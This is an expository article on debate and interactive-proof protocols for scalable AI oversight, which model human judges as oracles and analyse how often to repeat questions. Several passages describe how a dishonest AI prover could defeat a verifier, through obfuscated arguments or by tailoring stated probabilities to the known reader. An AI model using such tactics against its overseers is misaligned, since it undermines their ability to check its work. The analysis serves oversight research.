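# Interactive proofs with human judges as oracles: repeated questions and independent evidence

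## What it means to check a proof by asking people

An interactive proof is a way of checking a claim that the checker could not work out alone. A limited party, the verifier, exchanges messages with one or more stronger parties, the provers, whom it does not trust, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The idea dates from 1985, when *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, described proofs that have a very small chance of error and require the recipient to ask questions, not just read. AI safety researchers later took up the idea because AI systems write contracts, code and research reviews faster than anyone can read them. The quality of such work is often a matter of human judgement, so the verifier puts its questions to people.

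Designers of these procedures promise completeness and soundness. Completeness is the guaranteed minimum probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover argues for it honestly. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated probability, whatever a dishonest prover does. Soundness is demanding because it must hold against every dishonest strategy. A spot check that catches careless authors is not sound if an author who knows how it works can evade it.

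*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) writes the two probabilities as *c* and *s* and requires *c* > ½ > *s*. For judges whose answers to the same question can vary, it proves a result with *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. That gap is enough because the verifier can run the whole procedure many times and take the majority verdict, which reduces both kinds of error, provided the runs are independent.

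Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier who rejects everything is perfectly sound. Some designers give up a little completeness to get it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that rejects correct arguments whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities of the sub-claims changed slightly. The verifier cannot tell such an argument from a false one built the same way.

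### Why a person counts as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is a source of answers that a procedure can query in a single step but whose workings it cannot inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives human judgement and the web as examples. A person fits the description well enough, since anyone can ask a methodologist whether a study contains a clear flaw and get a yes or a no, with no program text behind the answer to read. A human-judgement oracle is an oracle whose answers stand for what a person, or a person drawn from some population, would say.

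Treating human judges as an oracle rules out the strongest classical methods for interactive proofs, because they need the program text. These methods rewrite a whole computation as algebra and test the algebra at random points, most of which don't correspond to any question a person could be asked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the central theorems about interactive proofs become false once the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. A result relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that only results of this kind matter for AI safety.

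Treating judgement as an oracle also defines a correct verdict as the one the judges would have reached by checking every step themselves. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the doubly-efficient debate work, aims to match the training incentives that unlimited human judgement would produce. If all the judges overlook the same flaw, a procedure that meets this goal will not catch it either, even though every theorem about the exchange of messages still holds.

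### Two provers who disagree

Debate is an interactive proof in which two provers argue opposite sides and only one can win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things.

One example shows how a judge can settle a claim too large to check directly. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many prime numbers lie below a billion, which nobody can count by hand. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds only one number remains, and the judge, who until then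 has only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime.

Disputes about ordinary work can narrow similarly. In an example from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system submits a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The second system says that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to one call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The human judge then only has to check which version the production system runs.

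All this assumes that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Debate needs two equally able systems that are properly motivated to oppose each other, one of which tells the truth, and Chen and colleagues think this may be unrealistic.

Complexity classes give a rough measure of how far each arrangement stretches a judge. A class is a set of yes-or-no problems grouped by the resources they take to solve. Four of them recur in this literature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* covers them all:

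- P: problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP: problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: the same as NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may grow exponentially.

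Each class contains the one above it in the list. Irving and colleagues match each of the first three to a task for the judge. A judge who answers questions directly can solve problems in P, one who checks a proposed answer can solve problems in NP, and one who referees a debate between perfect players can solve problems in PSPACE. Cross-examination, questioning separate copies of a prover that cannot see one another's answers, extends this to NEXP. Irving and colleagues call these correspondences analogies, and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

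### A review of 99 studies

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives it a plan in plain English: search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. Suppose the system concludes that caffeine does improve learning. A computer can rerun the statistics, but people have to judge whether a methodological flaw is "clear".

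Suppose the review rests on 99 studies, and its conclusion stands if a majority, at least 50, are sound and support it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same number and majority rule. The AI system marks each study as counting towards the conclusion or not, and the verifier has to decide whether to believe the marks.

If a methodologist needs two hours to read a study carefully, checking all 99 studies takes about 200 hours. Having five people read each study, to guard against one reader's mistakes, raises the total to 990 hours. That might be acceptable for one review that a policy depends on, but it is impractical for training, where a developer may need verdicts on thousands of reviews.

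Suppose the AI system has marked 66 of the 99 studies as counting towards the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 of those marks can be right, so at least 17 are wrong. Li and colleagues work in round proportions and find that one study picked at random from the marked ones has a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. With 17 wrong marks, ten different studies picked at random from the 66 would include at least one wrongly marked study about 96 per cent of the time. The verifier can therefore usually catch a false conclusion with ten readings instead of 99, as long as the readers judge those ten studies correctly.

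Random sampling no longer spares the verifier this reading if the AI system marks only 50 studies. A single false mark would then invalidate the conclusion, and ten random readings have only a one-in-five chance of finding it. The verifier would have to read all 50 to be certain. The work of checking depends on the margin, meaning how many false marks the conclusion can withstand, so a designer who looks only at the length of an argument will misjudge how much work it takes to check.

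An opponent can do better than random sampling because he can choose which step to challenge. In the simplest protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice writes out every step of the review and predicts what a human would say at each point of judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The verifier checks that step with at most one question to a person, and whoever is right about it wins. Bob has to go through the whole review to find that step, which is acceptable only because he is a machine and machine time is plentiful. Both provers may consult the oracle as often as they like, because for them a consultation means predicting a human answer. Only the verifier's questions go to real people and take up their time.

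Query complexity is the usual name for the number of questions the verifier must ask the oracle, or the number of bits the verifier must read. These two counts can differ. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts bits of the debate's transcript, on the grounds that human time is usually among the most expensive resources. It shows that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Bob can name one study out of 99 with seven bits, which take almost no time to read, but judging that study still takes two hours.

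### What the designer has to decide

Anyone building such a procedure for the caffeine review, or checking whether someone else's guarantee holds, has to work through six decisions. The order matters because "ask five times" means nothing until the designer has said what changes each time the question is asked.

1. Model the judge. Does the same question always get the same answer? If not, does the answer vary because one reader wavers or because the next reader is a different person?
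2. Set the number of repetitions. A study on which readers split 90 to 10 needs far fewer answers than one on which they split 55 to 45.
3. Say what independence means, separately for each thing that the guarantee assumes to be independent.
4. Choose the protocol: one prover or two, who picks the study to examine, and whether the verifier may question separate copies of a prover.
5. Allow for errors that the judges share. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats these as a weak point for debate. The post separates the full check, which is too expensive to run, from the protocol that skips most of its steps, and it places the training of the judges in the full check. A cleverer protocol therefore does not make up for badly trained readers.
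6. Test the assumptions on real people, and go back to the model of the judge if they fail.

### Three uses of the word "independent"

The third decision causes the most confusion because the literature applies one word to answers, to evidence and to copies of a prover.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, explicitly assume that the oracle's responses are independent even when the verifier repeats an identical query. This assumption fits a large pool of methodologists from which the verifier picks a new reader at random each time, but not a single methodologist who remembers having called study 12 sound on Monday and says so again on Tuesday. An answer is fresh if the oracle draws it independently of earlier answers to the same question, and persistent if it stays the same, right or wrong, however often the verifier asks.

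Pieces of evidence are independent if their errors are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed. The definition fixes the truth because 99 good studies of a real effect will mostly agree even when their errors are unrelated. But suppose 30 of the 66 marked studies used the same faulty exam from the same laboratory. Once a reader finds the fault, all 30 must be discounted, leaving 36 when the conclusion needs 50. Using a new reader for every study would not have prevented this, because the dependence is between the studies, not their readers.

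Copies of a prover are independent if they cannot communicate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that this is easy to arrange with a language model, by running it several times or deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question. The copies have the same training and biases, but this does no harm to cross-examination. The purpose of cross-examination is to stop Alice from fitting what she says about study 60 to what she has already said about study 12, so that she needs one consistent account from the start. Isolating the copies adds no evidence about the studies themselves, because if five copies of Alice all call study 12 sound, the verifier has still heard only one opinion about it.

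## Writing down the human judge as an oracle

One question from the caffeine review is enough to compare the models: "Does study 12 contain a clear methodological flaw?" Before anyone can prove anything about a procedure that puts this question to people, the designer has to write down what answers can come back. The simplest choice is a fixed function. Li and colleagues write it as

*O*: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}

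The input is the question, encoded as a string of *n* bits, and the output is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The answer to a question about study 12 is the same no matter who asks it or when.

The string has to contain everything the reader sees: the study, the definition of "clear flaw" and any argument the provers attach. Its length matters too, because a verifier could put all 99 studies into one long question and report a query complexity of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the length of a question towards the verifier's running time.

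If the judge is modeled as a fixed function, repeating a question adds no information. Completeness and soundness take their ideal values of 1 and 0, so the honest prover always wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this version as a warm-up, which is useful for working out a protocol even though it describes methodologists poorly.

### When the answer varies

In their own version of the caffeine example, Alice estimates a probability of ¾ that a human would call a certain study clearly flawed. A fixed function has no room for ¾. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, uses a stochastic oracle instead in its post on systematic human errors:

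*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*

*X* is the set of questions, *Y* the set of answers and Δ*Y* the set of probability distributions over answers. For study 12, suppose *H* gives "yes" probability 0.75 and "no" probability 0.25.

This formula describes one answer at a time. It leaves open how two answers to the same question are related, and the value of repetition depends entirely on that. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, distinguishes two cases. The work concerns AI systems as oracles, but the definitions carry over to people. Its fresh-response oracle gives fresh answers, and its cached-response oracle gives persistent ones, each fixed by a random draw on the first call. If *p* is the probability of a yes, then:

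- with fresh answers, the chance of two yeses in a row is *p*², or about 56 per cent for study 12;
- with persistent answers, it is *p*, or 75 per cent, because the second answer merely repeats the first.

A methods committee that rules once on study 12 and files its ruling is a persistent oracle. The committee could have ruled either way, but everyone who asks later gets the same ruling.

Persistent answers limit what a verifier can learn by repeating a question. Suppose that flawed and sound studies are equally common, and that readers answer "flawed" with probability 0.75 for a flawed study and 0.25 for a sound one. Wang proves that, with persistent answers to a single informative question, the verifier's best possible success rate is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two answer distributions. For yes-or-no answers, *d* is the difference between the two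 probabilities of a yes. Here *d* is 0.5, so the verifier can be right at most 75 per cent of the time, however often it asks. With fresh answers, its error shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

### When the readers differ

A figure of 0.75 could describe a profession in which every reader wavers, or one in which three quarters of the readers have a strict view of flaws and the rest a lenient one. A population model keeps these apart by drawing a judge first and an answer second. If the verifier picks reader *j* with probability π*ⱼ*, and that reader says yes to question *x* with probability *pⱼ*(*x*), then the overall chance of a yes is

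*p̄*(*x*) = Σ*ⱼ* π*ⱼ* *pⱼ*(*x*)

Wang uses a formula of the same form for an AI system that sends each query to one of several sub-networks. The caller sees the answer but not which sub-network produced it.

Suppose that three quarters of methodologists are strict and call study 12 flawed 95 per cent of the time, while the rest are lenient and call it flawed 15 per cent of the time. The average is still 75 per cent. Suppose also that each reader's answers are independent once we know whether the reader is strict or lenient. The table gives the chance of a second yes after a first yes.

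| Model of the judge | Ask the same reader again | Ask a new reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | 100% | 100% |
| Stochastic oracle, fresh answers | 75% | 75% |
| Stochastic oracle, persistent answers | 100% | 100% |
| Population of strict and lenient readers | 91% | 75% |

The 91 per cent arises because a first yes makes it more likely that the reader is strict. In general, the chance of two yeses from one reader exceeds the chance of one yes from each of two readers by the variance of *pⱼ* across the population, which is 0.12 here. Whom the verifier asks matters unless all readers have the same *pⱼ*.

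This difference can break a protocol. In the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice states a probability for each judgement and Bob may dispute one. The verifier then compares her figure with the share of yes answers it collects. If all the answers come from one strict reader, that share is near 95 per cent, so an honest Alice who said 75 loses, while a dishonest Alice who knows which reader the verifier is asking can say 95 and win. Completeness and soundness both fail, even though the average in the model is exactly right.

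Drawing a new reader at random for every answer restores the stochastic oracle. The readers have to come from the population whose answers Alice is supposed to predict, so the first twenty volunteers may not be a suitable sample.

### What the independence clause assumes

Holland and colleagues give the clause in full: answers are "independent, including responses to repeated instances of the same query". Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption by modelling each response as an independent random variable. This assumption is demanding in four ways when applied to people.

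The first concerns readers' memory of their own earlier verdicts. Wang's model accounts for this memory by letting the distribution of an answer depend on the whole record of earlier questions and answers. The simpler oracle is the special case in which that record makes no difference. Wang's definition of a fresh answer is weaker than a designer might expect, because it allows the distribution to shift as the record grows. If it does, the average of the answers does not estimate any one reader's view or any stable share of the profession.

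Order matters for a similar reason. The simple oracle assigns a probability to the text of a question, regardless of when the question is asked. But readers who have just seen three terrible studies may judge study 12 more favorably than readers who have just seen three excellent ones.

The oracle's definition treats "Is study 12 sound?" and "Does study 12 contain a clear flaw?" as separate strings and does not relate their answers. Wang shows that even when answers are persistent, a verifier can gather evidence by asking several different informative questions, whose answers are independent in the model once the truth is fixed. Rewording a question usually doesn't get around persistence with a human judge, because the judge recognises the study and stays consistent.

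Finally, the readers must not confer. If the second reader sees the first reader's mark or hears about study 12 from someone else, the second answer is not independent, even though it comes from a new person. Readers also must not see the share of yeses that Alice predicts, unless her prediction is part of the question and the model describes how people answer after seeing it.

### Is the reader's answer the truth?

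If the judges' own full check defines the right verdict, the definition has to allow for their answers to vary. Let *M* be the full plan for the review, with a question to the oracle wherever the plan calls for judgement. With a fixed oracle, the right verdict is whatever *M* outputs. With a stochastic oracle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a claim as true if *M* accepts it with probability above ⅔ and as false if *M* accepts it with probability below ⅓. If *M* would accept a claim 55 per cent of the time, depending on who read the studies, the claim has no right verdict under this definition and the guarantee does not cover it.

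This definition is reasonable for some work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from drafting laws and contracts, whose meaning a court may have to settle. Methodologists may also get to decide whether a flaw in study 12 is "clear", but they don't decide whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's ¾ is a prediction about readers, so if about three quarters of them call the study flawed, she wins the dispute even if the study is sound.

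UK AISI uses a standard that is independent of the judges. It claims that *M*(*H*), the full check run with real people, is safe. For this to hold, the check has to repeat questions often enough to overcome random noise, and rely on other questions where people are systematically wrong.

The two definitions give different soundness claims:

- If the full check by these readers would reject the review, the verifier accepts it with probability at most *s*.
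- If caffeine does not improve learning, the verifier accepts a review concluding that it does with probability at most *s*.

Proofs about the exchange of messages establish the first. The second needs a further premise that links the readers' answers to the facts, such as a limit on the share of questions they get wrong. Suppose that the full check would endorse one in ten reviews with false conclusions, and that repeated runs have brought *s* down to 1 per cent. The verifier may still accept nearly 11 per cent of the false reviews: the 10 per cent that the full check endorses, plus 1 per cent of the remainder. Further runs reduce only the second part. Completeness also guarantees a high chance of acceptance for any claim that the full check endorses, including a false one, if the prover argues for it as the protocol prescribes.

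### Human-assisted Turing machines

Computer scientists included people in their models of computation before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a complexity model based on a human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary abstract computer that can pass questions to a person. They wanted a common measure for the hard problems of artificial intelligence and a way to tell human users from programs automatically.

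Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* defines four versions of the human oracle. The first is a collection of yes-or-no problems that the person can decide in constant time. The second attaches to each problem a function that relates the length of the question to the time the person takes. The third gives each problem a probability *pᵢ* that the person answers correctly, and the fourth gives each a utility, because people do better on tasks that pay. The debate models leave out time and pay, although both matter when a reading takes two hours.

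In Shahaf and Amir's older model, *pᵢ* is the chance that an answer is correct, which requires a correct answer apart from what people say, whereas the stochastic oracle's *p* is the chance that the answer is yes. If readers are right about study 12 with probability 0.75, independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as more of them answer. If the designer knows only that readers say yes with probability 0.75, more answers will confirm that figure but won't establish whether yes is correct.

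Yampolskiy also quotes a 2003 definition from computer security, by von Ahn and colleagues, that treats people and questions separately. It requires some fraction of humans to match the true answer on more than a stated share of questions drawn from a given distribution. A designer who uses this form has to specify which readers are good enough and on which questions, neither of which can be read from a single accuracy figure.

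Shahaf and Amir's approach also shows how a machine can save human effort without a prover, as in one of their examples, retold by Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013) in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*. A machine must label *n* items, each with a number attached. The correct label is 1 if the number exceeds a threshold that the machine does not know. A person can label any item correctly. The machine sorts the items by number, asks the person about the middle one, and learns the labels of everything on one side of it. It repeats this on the rest, so a thousand items take about ten questions instead of a thousand.

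That saving depends on a rule that lets one answer determine many others. The caffeine review has no such rule, since a verdict on study 12 gives no information about study 13, so the verifier needs provers to guide what it checks. The saving also depends heavily on the oracle being right, because one wrong answer about the first middle item can mislabel up to half the list. In *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation*, Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) later developed the counting of human effort into the Human Oracle Model and used it to compare several existing systems.

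In some designs, the human cannot affect the verdict. Cintioli (2005) describes Uwe Schöning's robust machines, which must give the right output even when the human helper is wrong or is replaced by someone else. Good answers only make the machines faster. This approach is possible when the machine could reach the right answer unaided, given enough time. It doesn't help when the purpose of the procedure is to find out what people would judge.

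### Why the provers get the oracle as well

To argue honestly, the provers need access to the oracle, which means being able to predict human answers. Each step in Alice's record of the review depends on earlier judgements. For example, whether study 12 stays in determines which numbers enter the statistics. Alice needs to predict what readers would say about study 12 before she can write the next step, and Bob needs to make his own predictions to know which of hers to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a model to base these predictions on what it learns about human judgement in its initial training and while practising debate against itself. Once training ends, the human raters are no longer involved, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

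When an oracle gives a fresh answer to each query, Alice and the verifier can share it and still get different answers to the same question. Alice can know that 75 per cent of readers would call study 12 flawed without knowing what the next reader will say, so the stochastic protocol has her state a probability. The same honest statement would fail against a persistent oracle, because a verifier who repeated the question would get either all yeses or all noes, and neither matches 75 per cent.

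The provers' predictions also have to be extremely accurate. In the published protocol, Alice loses a dispute if her figure differs from the readers' observed share by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how strongly the final verdict responds to changes in the answer probabilities. For *K* = 1 the tolerance is 1/600, so a prediction of 75 per cent fails if the readers' share is 74 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be attributing too much power to AI systems, and they leave open whether provers could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately correct.

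### What the machine knows and the reader doesn't

A single oracle shared by everyone cannot represent a prover that knows more than the judge. For example, an AI system might have learned from millions of papers to recognise invented exam scores, and it might suspect study 12 immediately. A methodologist shown the same scores would say "I don't know". Explaining the suspicion in steps a methodologist could judge might take more steps than even a machine could write.

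*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for the debaters' learned intuition. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers yes or no, the debaters' oracle gives the same answer, and it also answers some questions that the human oracle can't. The post also assumes a program that can replace any question to the debaters' oracle with a longer computation that consults only the human oracle, and a cost function that limits the length of the replacement.

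Ideally, Alice expands only the step in dispute. She writes the short argument, relying on her intuition, and Bob picks a step. Alice expands that step into steps small enough for a person to check, Bob picks one of those, and the verifier asks a person at most one question. If the short argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 more, Alice writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

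The scheme fails because the debaters' oracle can also say "I don't know". Alice can answer yes or no anyway, and Bob may not know which of her answers is false. The post's example is a large number, the product of two secret primes, which Alice claims is prime. She divides the possible factors into many intervals and asserts for each one that it contains no factor. Bob can test efficiently whether a number is prime, so he knows that she is wrong. But at most two of her assertions are false, and finding them would require factoring the number. In the single-oracle model, Bob could always find the false step by going through the whole record. A designer who relies on that model therefore has to be sure that the provers know the answer to every question the argument depends on.

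### Signs that the model does not fit

A designer can detect some poorly fitting oracle models by having a few readers judge a few studies twice. If the same reader changes a verdict on an unchanged study, the judge is not a fixed function. If readers agree with themselves more often than with one another, a single stochastic oracle does not fit, and the designer needs the population model. With the strict and lenient readers above, two verdicts on study 12 would match about 87 per cent of the time if they came from the same reader and about 63 per cent if they came from different readers. A reader who always repeats the first verdict may have firm opinions or may just remember the earlier answers.

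Other signs appear in the share of yeses. If it changes when someone rewords the question, the designer has to keep to one wording, because the paraphrases are not interchangeable. If it differs between morning and afternoon, the answer depends on more than the question. Crouser and colleagues point out that people become slower and less accurate when they get tired or bored. If the share changes once readers can see their colleagues' marks, the marks are influencing them.

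Crouser and colleagues point out that a reader may want more information before deciding, which is another problem that no choice of probabilities can fix. A methodologist asked about study 12 might reply, "Did the people marking the exams know who had taken caffeine?" An oracle cannot ask such a question, because it answers from its input alone. If many readers ask the same thing, the designer can add the missing fact to the question and treat the longer version as a new question, with its own distribution of answers. If each reader asks something different and someone on the staff improvises the replies, the readers are no longer answering the same question, so the designer cannot pool their answers as repeated draws.

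## Deciding how often to ask the same question

Having five readers judge every study takes 990 hours for the caffeine review and reduces errors less than one might expect. If each reader is right about a study 70 per cent of the time and their answers are independent, the majority of five is still wrong 16 per cent of the time. The majority of eleven is wrong 8 per cent of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality lets a designer work out how many answers are enough. Let *S* be the sum of *n* independent quantities, each between 0 and 1. In this case the formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* reduces to

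P(*S* − E[*S*] ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*t*²/*n*)

Let *S* count the wrong answers. If each reader is right with probability ½ + γ, the verifier expects (½ − γ)*n* wrong answers. The majority can be wrong only if *S* reaches *n*/2, which is γ*n* more than expected. Setting *t* = γ*n* gives an error of at most exp(−2γ²*n*), and this falls to δ or below once

*n* ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

For readers who are right 70 per cent of the time, γ is 0.2. To guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent, the bound requires *n* to be at least 57.6, so 58 readers suffice. This is more than necessary because the bound holds for every distribution on the same range. Summing the binomial probabilities shows that 31 readers are enough, with an error of 0.95 per cent.

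| Each reader is right | Readers for 1% error, by the bound | Readers for 1% error, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 58 | 31 |
| 60% | 231 | 133 |
| 55% | 922 | about 540 |

The number of readers needed depends far more on their accuracy than on the error target. Halving γ quadruples the number, while cutting the permitted error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles it. If defining "clear flaw" better raises readers' accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent, each question needs about 400 fewer readings. If readers are right less than half the time, γ is negative and extra readers make a wrong majority more likely.

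The same bound holds when the verifier draws readers from a finite pool without replacement, so it never has to risk asking anyone twice.

### Estimating a share

When Bob disputes Alice's stated probability for study 12, the verifier has to estimate a share of readers, not find a majority. The estimate can be too high or too low, so the bound on the chance of missing by more than ε doubles to 2exp(−2*n*ε²). Estimating the share to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence requires *n* to be at least ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060.

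At two hours each, 1,060 readings of a single study take 2,120 hours, more than twice the time five people would need to read all 99. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of readings required, just as halving a reader's edge over chance does. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 26,500 readings, and the stochastic debate protocol needs an even finer estimate. The verifier should ask for a yes or no instead of an estimate when that is enough.

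### Repeating a whole protocol

The calculation for a majority of readers also works for a majority of verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5 for their stochastic protocol, so each run gives the right verdict with probability at least 0.6, the figure for a reader in the third row of the table. The number of runs needed to bring both kinds of error down to 1 per cent is 231 by the bound and 133 by exact calculation.

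A dishonest Alice gains nothing by learning from the early runs and changing her tactics, because the limit of 2/5 holds against every strategy, including one that uses everything she has seen so far. But the verifier must make new random choices in each run, and the readers' answers must be fresh both within a run and between runs.

### When every step has to be right

If a verdict depends on 99 questions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, at least one of the 99 majorities will be wrong 63 per cent of the time. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the verifier can keep the total below 1 per cent by aiming for an error of 0.01/99 on each question. By Hoeffding's bound, this takes 116 readers per question, twice as many as before. The union bound holds even if errors on different questions are not independent.

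The number of readers per question therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Even so, 99 questions with 116 readers each still require nearly 23,000 hours of reading. A protocol in which the provers narrow their dispute to one study avoids most of this reading, because the verifier then needs a reliable majority on that study alone.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, asked when the logarithm is avoidable. In their model a procedure queries *N* inputs, each answer is right with probability at least *p* > ½, and errors are independent even when the procedure repeats a query. Any procedure that takes *d* queries without noise can reach an error of *Q* with about *d* log(*d*/*Q*) noisy ones, by majority vote at each step. The cost beyond that depends on the question:

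- Finding out whether at least one input is a 1 takes on the order of *N* log(1/*Q*) queries.
- Finding out whether the number of 1s is even takes on the order of *N* log(*N*/*Q*).
- Finding out whether at least *K* inputs are 1s takes on the order of *N* log(*m*/*Q*), where *m* is the smaller of *K* and *N* − *K*.

Without noise, all three take *N* queries. A sports tournament shows how some problems avoid the extra factor. To find the best of *N* teams, a tournament can have each pair play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. The long series come late, when few teams remain, so the total stays at about three games per team. Similarly, the verifier concentrates its repeated questions on the candidates still in contention. This doesn't work for the even-or-odd question, because an error about any input reverses the answer.

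The caffeine review's rule, at least 50 sound studies out of 99, has *m* = 49 and is among the rules that need many questions. The proof that the logarithm is unavoidable uses inputs at the threshold, where the procedure must distinguish *K* ones from *K* − 1. A review with 66 sound studies is easier to decide because it is well above the threshold.

A single early mistake can ruin Shahaf and Amir's threshold search, but fresh answers also make it possible to correct such mistakes. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues show that on the order of log(*N*/*Q*) noisy comparisons are enough for this kind of search, which is fewer than it would take to repeat every comparison until all of them are reliable.

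### When the answer never changes

None of these savings applies when answers are persistent. If the methods committee's filed ruling on study 12 has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, asking for it 58 times leaves that chance unchanged. Repeating the protocol doesn't help either. If a wrong ruling lets a false claim through, it does so in all 231 runs, because only the verifier's random choices change between runs. When readers' errors are partly correlated, asking more readers helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

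The verifier has to ask different questions instead, and sorting shows how much this can help. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) considers *n* items with a true order. Each pair can be compared only once, and the comparison is right with probability at least ½ + γ. The paper's examples are a football league whose results are already in and a set of items in which one expert compares each pair.

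If repetition were allowed, the verifier could use an ordinary sorting method, repeat each comparison on the order of log *n* times, and recover the true order. Without repetition, the verifier cannot recover the exact order for large *n*, because it has only one noisy comparison as direct evidence of which of two neighbouring items comes first. It can instead choose the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, this order puts every item within *O*(log *n*) places of its true position.

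A wrong order may disagree with the true one on *d* pairs. It fits the comparisons at least as well as the true order only if at least half of those *d* comparisons are wrong. The proof reuses the formula for repeated questions, with *d* different questions in place of *n* repetitions, to show that the chance of this is at most exp(−2*d*γ²). At γ = 0.2, a particular wrong order that disagrees on 58 pairs has at most a 1 per cent chance of fitting the comparisons at least as well as the true one. If it disagrees on only one pair, the chance can be as high as 30 per cent, and no further question of the permitted kind will lower it.

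Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, show that this is close to the best possible, because no algorithm can reliably keep the largest displacement below the order of log *n*. Their method achieves a displacement of that order in about *n* log *n* steps, as fast as sorting without errors, if fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong. The earlier method tolerates any error rate below one half, but the proven upper bound on its running time is too large to be useful in practice. At an error rate of 30 per cent, Geissmann and colleagues' formula for that bound gives *n* raised to a power of more than four million.

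For the caffeine review, this suggests showing the committee many different pairs of studies and asking which study in each pair is better conducted. The answers could show roughly where study 12 ranks among all 99. Someone would still have to decide where the line between acceptable and flawed lies, and the ranking would not settle study 12's status if it fell near that line. The method also requires the committee's errors to be unrelated across pairs. A committee that overrates large studies will make the same mistake about study 12 in pair after pair. Braverman and Mossel can relax strict independence, but only if each comparison has at least its stated chance of being right whatever the other answers were, and a shared bias like this violates that condition too.

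### When most answers may be wrong

Majority voting needs more right answers than wrong ones. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990; presented at a conference in 1988) describes a verifier that needs fewer right answers. The verifier consults a truthful, all-powerful prover over a line controlled by an adversary, who can block or alter messages, but some fraction of them gets through intact. The noise is on the line to the prover, rather than in the judge as in the models discussed so far.

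Suppose each message has a one in ten chance of arriving intact, independently of the others. If the verifier asks the same question 44 times, the chance of receiving at least one genuine answer exceeds 99 per cent. However, about 40 of the 44 answers may be forgeries, and these may all agree with each other, so the verifier still has to work out which answer is genuine.

The verifier can find the right answer by having advisers who disagree play against each other. Suppose it must decide whether White can force a win from a given position in a board game that ends after a reasonable number of moves. Two separate advisers give conflicting answers, and one of them is truthful. The verifier has the adviser who said White can win play White and the other play Black. The truthful adviser has chosen the winning side and plays it perfectly, so the loser was lying. The verifier only has to check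 that the moves are legal and see who wins. With more advisers, it matches two who disagree, discards the loser and repeats.

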